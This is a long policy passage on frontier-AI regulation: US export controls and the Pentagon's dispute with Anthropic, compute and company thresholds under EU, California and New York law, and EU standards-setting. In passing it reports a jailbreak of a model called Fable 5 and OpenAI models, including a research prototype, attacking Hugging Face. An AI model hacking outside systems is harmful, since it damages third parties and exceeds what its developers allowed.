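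Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The Export Control Reform Act shields decisions made under it from most ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to argue either that the government exceeded its authority or that it violated the Constitution. Because the department has withdrawn the directive, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

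Even if the order had been lawful, nationality would have been the wrong basis for restricting access, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. Had Anthropic been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left the model open to American criminals while shutting out hospital security teams in Canada and some of the engineers who maintained the safeguards. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone only because it couldn't do what the letter required, but that was closer to what a safety regulator might have ordered. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' nationality, so a second order of this kind might lead it to block only foreign users.

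The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests frontier models but has no power to restrict them. That power belongs to the export-control bureau, which does not evaluate models. Kessler said the government based the order on its own assessment of the risks. The public has not seen that assessment or any standard it applied.

This matters for the developers' race because of the incentive it created. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has tools to use if they don't follow the voluntary route for pre-release review that President Trump had set up ten days before the order. The threat is credible, and developers seem to have noticed. On 26 June OpenAI said it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. But a penalty slows a race only if companies know what triggers it and expect it to fall on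 their rivals too. The June order took one company's best models off the market while competitors, according to that company's tests, kept selling models with the ability that had caused the alarm. A developer could respond by being more careful, by staying on good terms with officials, or by telling them less. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can be used against them.

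The think tank proposes that Congress require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the government suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The time limit would not have affected Fable 5, because the government lifted its controls after 18 days, but the written finding would have required officials to explain what a jailbroken Fable 5 could do that other models could not.

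### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Three months earlier, the government had used its power as a customer against the same company. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the facts. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude could not yet do such work safely and reliably.

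On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its contracts, or perhaps compel its services under the Defense Production Act. Together the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation under two separate statutes, so two courts have ruled on it.

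In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it couldn't trust the company.

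The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the second statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. The results differ partly because the California statute concerns what an "adversary" might do to a system, while the second covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority held that manipulating a system need not involve bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the department finds unreasonable, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a trade group that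 supported Anthropic in court.

The judges also interpreted the same facts differently. Claude had once refused requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as evidence that the model might fail the military during an operation. Lin noted that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Lin had seen the designation as retaliation for speech, but the D.C. Circuit attributed it to the failed contract negotiations.

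Both decisions stand for now. A permanent injunction blocks the designation that Lin struck down, but the other remains in force, so the Pentagon can still make contractors remove Anthropic's products from work they do for it (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had announced no decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

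*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues in the Pentagon's favour that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of a vital technology, commanders can't be sure it will work when they need it. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. A designation goes further, because it also stops other contractors from using the product in their work for the Pentagon. Procurement could make developers safer, since a large customer can require testing or security as a condition of sale. But here the government used it to penalise a developer for limiting how its model could be used, which gives other developers a reason to set fewer limits.

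### Why agencies can't simply stretch old statutes

It is now harder for a US civilian agency to fill the gaps by reading its old powers broadly. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, a judge who found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

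The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Suppose the Consumer Product Safety Commission declared that frontier models are "articles" and must pass its tests before release. A court would decide the meaning of "article" without deferring to the commission. It would probably then ask whether Congress clearly meant a 1972 law about dangerous household goods to let the commission regulate the AI industry. The commission would very likely lose. It would have a much better chance if it recalled one dangerous toy with a chatbot inside, because it has always recalled dangerous products.

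Losing such a case can delay regulation by years. The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, arguing that nicotine is a drug. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, although the agency's statute seemed broad enough to support it, and Congress did not grant the authority until 2009. A frontier developer could develop many generations of models in that time.

These doctrines constrain federal agencies, but not Congress, state legislatures or other countries. They also seem to weigh less when the government invokes national security. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that in the Anthropic case, the court reasoned that security concerns were grounds for resolving ambiguity in the government's favour. This deference has limits, since the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that a statute on international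 emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. Still, an administration that wants to act quickly against a frontier model has more legal room if it calls the problem a security threat than if it calls it a safety problem. Security powers also let it act against one company by private letter, without publishing a standard. Only Congress can give a civilian agency comparable power over frontier models, and it would have to do so explicitly.

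## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

A legislature that gives an agency power over frontier models also has to decide which companies and models the law covers. The choice affects the race, because a penalty that applies to one company but not its rival leaves the rival free to race. A good rule therefore covers close rivals alike and leaves out the thousands of businesses that aren't in the race. Lawmakers can define coverage by what people use a model for, how much computation went into training it, what it can do, or which company built it.

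### Lines based on use

A use-based law applies to AI in particular activities, such as hiring or lending, whoever built the model. It addresses harms that legislators already understand and covers simple software as well as frontier models. This is the usual approach in countries without a frontier developer. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found that prohibitions there target what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Three-quarters of the binding instruments they recorded don't define general-purpose AI. These governments can reach a local employer more easily than a foreign developer, but Schwab and colleagues warn that such laws can then be enforced only after harm occurs.

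Use-based rules can be expensive because they apply to so many people. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions materially affected a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance or similar services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The paper's example is a small business, which the bill exempted as a user of AI, but a larger employer could have needed one. A court might have rejected that reading, but employers would have been unsure until it ruled.

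Use-based rules don't cover dangers that arise before anyone uses the model. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, the hospital or bank that buys it can do little to detect the problem and may be among those it deceives.

### The computation lines in law

Training computation is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

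*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, puts a general-purpose model in the stricter "systemic risk" category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The size of the company doesn't matter. The Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

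California's training compute threshold for frontier models is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

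New York first set different thresholds from California's. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computation to train. It also covered smaller models that a developer had trained with the help of one of these, if the computation cost over $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's computation and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a law modelled on California's, with the same definition of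 a frontier model (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*).

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law that combines the lower computation threshold with a test of company size. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply the rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and only if the developer earns over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

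### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Commission's guidelines give an approximation that works for many language models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³), or 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is almost ten times the EU threshold and just below California's. The total would be smaller if the model used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do.

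A regulator can check the figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Under the guidelines' assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip, this run would take about 54 million chip-hours, or 45 days on 50,000 chips.

If the developer then spends another 10²⁵ FLOP on fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers), the total rises to 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

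| Law or proposal | Computation line | Company test | Does it cover the model at first? | After the later training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | None | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | No | Yes |
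| Anthropic's proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | If the company passes the test | If the company passes the test |

California and New York explicitly count a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the developer planned the later training from the start, it became a frontier developer when the first run began, because the definition includes anyone who "intends to use" that much computing power. The EU also counts the later training, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model. That makes no difference here, because the model was already far above the threshold.

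The answers change if another company does the later training. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. A third of 9.6 × 10²⁵ is 3.2 × 10²⁵, so the 10²⁵ used in the later training is too little. But if the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the bar at a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same work makes it a provider. California's law is less clear. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used" more than 10²⁶. The modified model's total is above that, but the second company has used only 10²⁵.

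For a model close to a compute threshold, the purpose of the computation can also affect whether the rules cover it. The EU guidelines count computation used to generate private training data, including samples the developer throws away, but not computation used for safety tests or for training a separate model that scores answers. SB 53's definition doesn't mention generated data. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states could answer such questions differently, so that a model is a frontier model in one state but not in another. California, New York and Illinois now use nearly identical wording, which makes this less likely, although each state will interpret its own law.

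Estimates are also imprecise, and the EU accepts an error of up to 30%. With an error of that size, the original run could have used anywhere between 6.7 × 10²⁵ and 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a developer could make an honest estimate and still be wrong about whether California's law applies.

### How a computation line goes stale

As chips become cheaper, ordinary models cross compute thresholds meant for exceptional ones. In December 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP at tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross that threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The same may happen to California's threshold of 10²⁶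 FLOP. Only a handful of models exceed it now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The research group Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

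These figures count models rather than companies. Two hundred models would be much easier to supervise if they came from fifteen companies than if each came from a different one. A revenue test limits the heavier duties to the larger companies.

Models with dangerous abilities can also stay below the compute threshold. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP at first would take 6.25 × 10²⁴ four years later, which is below even the EU threshold.

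A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, which is called distillation. In the EU, the computation used to train the large model doesn't count towards the small model's total, but the computation used to generate private training data with the large model does. New York's original Act covered distillation directly, but the amendment removed that clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

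Some systems gain ability from computation at the time of use, which does not count as training. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it is given more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can also run dozens of small models together on one task. But if the rules counted computation at use, a popular but weak model might exceed the threshold simply by answering many questions.

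A developer may also never release a model. The EU's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a developer trains only for its own research. California's law applies from training onward, so it would cover a research prototype like the one that helped to attack Hugging Face, provided its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

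Moving the compute threshold can't solve all of these problems. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, it would stop presuming that many ordinary models carry systemic risk, but it would also miss more small models with dangerous abilities. Lowering the threshold would do the reverse.

Governments have also been slow to update their thresholds. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, without a new law. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late July.

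In California, only the legislature can change the definition of which developers the law covers. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, an amendment removed the Attorney General's power to adjust it. The state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must favour simple definitions that outsiders can check and that let developers know before training begins whether they are covered. Simplicity, verifiability and predictability are good reasons to keep a computation threshold, even an imperfect one.

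### Measuring capability directly

Lawmakers could decide which models to cover by what the models can do, since that is what concerns them. A capability threshold would cover a small model that can design a weapon but not a huge one that can't. It would also account for the computation a model uses when it runs, as long as testers gave the model enough time and the right tools.

The EU's legal test already depends on capability. The amount of computation used creates only a presumption that a model is capable enough to be covered, and the developer can rebut it by showing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, for example with benchmark results. The developer bears the burden of proof and has to meet its duties while the Commission decides. It can't rebut the presumption by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, which is sensible because safeguards can fail, as the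 Fable 5 jailbreak showed.

The EU, however, compares models with each other. The guidelines define high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise. The rising level keeps the number of covered models small, but a model that could help someone make a bioweapon is still dangerous after a better model appears. A fixed test of dangerous abilities would avoid this problem, though it would cover more models each year.

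Either kind of test needs good measurements. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for benchmarks to supplement the computation threshold, but the Commission made work on systemic-risk criteria one of its lower priorities for 2026. In the United States, the executive order that set up voluntary pre-release review sets no computation threshold and leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

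Ball and Ramakrishnan think capability is a poor criterion for deciding whom a law covers. Experts disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and one purpose of regulation is to find out. Capabilities also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This last objection is the strongest, but it is much weaker if the law decides who must test their models based on computation or characteristics of the company. The test results could then determine the developer's other obligations, and the developer couldn't escape the law by testing less.

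### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend heavily on frontier AI. Their sample law applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computation.

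Supporters of regulating whole developers, rather than individual models, compare AI with banking. Regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but they supervise a whole bank because its products can become dangerous overnight if it manages its risks badly. The safety of a widely used AI system likewise depends on how its developer monitors it, responds to new attacks and controls access. Some dangers don't come from any particular model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

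A company test also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how large a change makes a model new. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company might instead report at regular intervals on what it has found in all its models, with an extra report before any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. Someone would still have to decide which gains are substantial, which is difficult.

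The administrative cost should be low. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States. Companies might try to divide their spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and California and New York already count affiliates' revenue. Accounting questions would remain, such as how much of a data centre's cost counts as AI research, but regulators and auditors are better at handling these than at measuring deception in a model.

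People who prefer rules on models can object that a dangerous model may come from a small company. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Schwab and colleagues report that Mistral and Cohere, two well-known developers outside the United States and China, are below California's computation threshold on published estimates. If cheap models became able to help people make bioweapons, a law that covered only the biggest spenders would miss many of those models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, but reply that the most advanced developers would still need special rules and that society would also have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer to how to regulate dangerous systems behind the frontier.

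People who prefer rules on uses can raise the same objection to rules on models as defenders of general law do, and can add that a developer often can't see how its customers use a model. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't by itself make a business a developer under New York's law. The law therefore does little about an employer that uses such an application to make biased hiring decisions. But hiring and lending laws can apply alongside rules for developers.

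### Choosing and combining the tests

Spending identifies frontier developers better than revenue does. A well-funded start-up could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and use it privately for a year without selling anything. In California it would have the basic duties of a frontier developer but not the heavier ones, because it had no revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion on research. Spending thresholds also need updating, but the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

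Whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or" greatly affects which developers and models it covers. Anthropic's proposal would apply only when the training run and the company are both large, so it would leave out a dangerous model from a small developer and a small distilled model from a large one. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover both kinds of developer, but it would also bring in many harmless models as computing became cheaper. To reduce the burden, a law could require little more than a notification from companies that meet only the computation test, and let an authority exempt models that turn out to be weak.

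A power to designate particular models, like the Commission's, could cover a small model that meets neither test. But the authority has to know that the model exists and have evidence of what it can do, and a developer the law doesn't cover may not provide either. Designation may also come too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

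## Writing technical standards and keeping them up to date

Once a law covers a developer, someone has to work out what the developer's duties mean in practice. Suppose a law tells companies A and B to "manage severe risks", including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Company A gives its model a multiple-choice biology test with the safeguards on. Company B removes the safeguards and runs a trial in which novices plan laboratory work with the model's help. Both can report that they have managed the risk, but A finishes months earlier. A vague duty favours the company that reads it least strictly, so it does little to slow a race between developers.

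To make the duty the same for both, somebody has to define a test, a limit and the evidence a developer must produce. Suppose the test is B's trial, and the limit is a 10-point rise in the novices' success rate. Of 100 novices who use the model, 12 produce a workable plan, against 5 of 100 who use only a search engine. The rise is 7 points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15 points, so the true figure could easily be above the limit. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 5 to 9. The rule therefore has to specify the size of the trial and who bears the burden of proof. On the smaller trial's results, the model fails if the developer must show that the rise is below 10 points, but passes if the regulator must show that it is above 10.

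Legislatures often leave such details to technical standards, documents in which experts agree on common requirements, methods or definitions.

### How a standard gains legal force

The EU has a formal system for this. Since 1985 its product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards bodies, as the European Commission explained in reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. A harmonised standard, the kind that carries legal weight, goes through five steps:

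1. The Commission sends a request to a recognised standards body. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national bodies, in May 2023, and amended the request in 2025.
2. A committee of experts drafts the text. CEN and CENELEC had set up theirs, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through their national standards body, and Commission officials attend without drafting.
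3. The committee seeks consensus, which means settling serious objections rather than getting everyone to agree. National bodies then comment and vote in a public enquiry, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. Anyone who follows the standard now benefits from a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the burden of proof shifts to public authorities, which have to show that the product breaks the law.

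Companies can still prove compliance without following the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can also object to a referenced standard, and the Commission may then withdraw the reference.

Only one standard has completed all five steps for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it gained its official reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a company that provides high-risk AI systems organises, controls and documents its work. That is one of the ten areas in the Commission's request, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The other areas include risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A company that sells a hiring tool can therefore follow an official standard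 for quality management, but not yet for how accurate the tool should be.

### Four kinds of guidance

| Document | Who writes it | What a company gains by following it | Does it cover frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard | Experts from national standards bodies worldwide | A certificate, if an auditor approves | Yes, but only how the organisation manages AI |
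| EN 18286 (2026), a European harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC's committee | A presumption of conformity on quality management | No, only high-risk systems |
| AI Risk Management Framework (2023), US government guidance | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Nothing automatic | Yes, in general terms |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Independent experts appointed by the Commission | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption | Yes, in detail |

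With international standards, companies don't have to meet different rules in each country, and the EU prefers to use them where it can. But the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for use under the AI Act because the standard's goals and definitions don't match the Act's. An organisation can use the standard to pursue its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people outside the organisation.

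NIST can publish guidance without a vote by national bodies, but no company has to follow it. State laws can give it some legal weight. Texas gives a company accused of violating its AI law a defence if the company found the problem through its own review and substantially followed NIST's guidance. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks, though it doesn't specify which standards to use.

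Nobody is yet writing harmonised standards for general-purpose models, because the Commission's request concerns high-risk systems. The code of practice fills that gap.

### The code of practice

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which the EU regulates more strictly. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They took about nine months and revised it several times after comments from companies, civil society and other experts. The third draft had 16 safety commitments, by the European Commission's count, and the final version of July 2025 has ten.

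Its full text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Each signatory promises to write a safety framework that sorts every systemic risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The company must also estimate when one of its models will reach the next tier. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail.

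Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this decision and lists the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can examine more than the scores. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year.

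These promises go well beyond the Seoul commitments, under which a company could publish almost any framework. But the code doesn't set the limit in the bioweapon example. Company A could set it at 5 points and company B at 20, as long as each defined its tiers, applied an "appropriate" margin and justified the result. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, so the developers' limits may eventually converge. Until they do, a company that sets a low limit is at a disadvantage to a rival that sets a higher one.

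The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list, but the Act still binds them if they offer their models in the EU.

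Signing the code of practice gives less protection than following a harmonised standard. According to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or produce inadequate standards. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, these specifications carry a presumption of conformity and can cover general-purpose models.

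### How late standards delayed a law

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards were not ready. As early as 2024, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported that the committee was struggling to agree on what each standard should cover.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures the standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

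Some standards will miss that date. According to its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, reached enquiry in May 2026, eight months late, and is forecast for publication in January 2027. The entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, on keeping logs, lists a 15-month delay and a forecast of 30 May 2027. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) also did not go out for enquiry until May.

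The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), usually known as the AI Omnibus, therefore postponed most of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in writing the standards and in appointing national authorities. Cooley notes that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the old deadline.

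The Commission had first proposed that the rules for hiring tools and similar systems apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest, according to a footnote in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). That would have given companies time to read the standards, but it would also have given committee members whose employers wanted a later start a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive but leave little room for further delay. If the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to reference it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about three months to adapt.

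Postponement also has effects that last beyond the 16 months. The Act generally exempts a high-risk system first sold before the rules apply, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. So a hiring tool that goes on sale in 2027 can escape rules that would have covered it under the original timetable. Companies that prepared for August 2026 also spent money that their slower competitors saved, and they may be less prompt next time.

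The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. They have applied since August 2025, partly because the code was ready just in time.

### The pacing problem

Law often changes more slowly than the technology it governs, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. The periods below show how large the gap is. The model dates come from OpenAI's release announcements.

| From | To | Months |
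|---|---|---|
| Request for AI standards, May 2023 | Official reference to the first one, October 2026 | 41 |
| Request for AI standards, May 2023 | Forecast publication of the logging standard, May 2027 | 48 |
| Appointment of the code's authors, autumn 2024 | Publication of the code, July 2025 | 9 |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 7 |
| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 4 |

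When the Commission made its request, OpenAI's best model was GPT-4. By the time the first standard was ready, it was GPT-5.6. At an average of five and a half months between models, a developer would release about seven in that time.

Not every standard goes out of date as fast as the models change. Record-keeping practices that were good for GPT-4 are probably still good for GPT-5.6. The choice of tests and limits dates quickly, since a new model may get full marks on an old test or have an ability that nobody thought to test. A slow consensus process is therefore tolerable for standards on definitions, records and management, but tests of dangerous abilities need a schedule closer to the code's six-monthly updates.

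Writing standards faster does not remove the Collingridge dilemma, described in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The Commission's first yearly review of the AI Act shows the early half of the dilemma. In May and June 2025, the Commission asked member states whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Most saw no need or thought it premature, because they had hardly any experience of the rules. One suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing laws covered the danger well enough and only flagged it for monitoring.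 Its report came out in May 2026, and two months later OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The proposed ban wouldn't have prevented this, since OpenAI did not intend its models to spread malware, which shows how hard it is to write the right rule in advance, even for someone who has identified roughly the right danger.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. That is a reason to require more evidence before an open-weight release, which a developer can't undo, although it doesn't show how much more.

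### Four ways to revise a rule

**Delegated powers.** A legislature can let the executive change specified details without a new law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add high-risk uses and revise the compute threshold. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three. This is quick by legislative standards, but the power is narrow. The Commission can add a high-risk use only if it falls within one of eight areas already in the Act and is at least as risky as the uses listed there, and adding a prohibition still requires a new law.

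Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review the two lists every year and to carry out a wider evaluation by August 2028, then every four years. A fixed timetable prevents officials from forgetting a rule, but it doesn't oblige them to change anything. The code's safety chapter recommends reviewing the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years, plus emergency updates that could take effect immediately in very rare cases.

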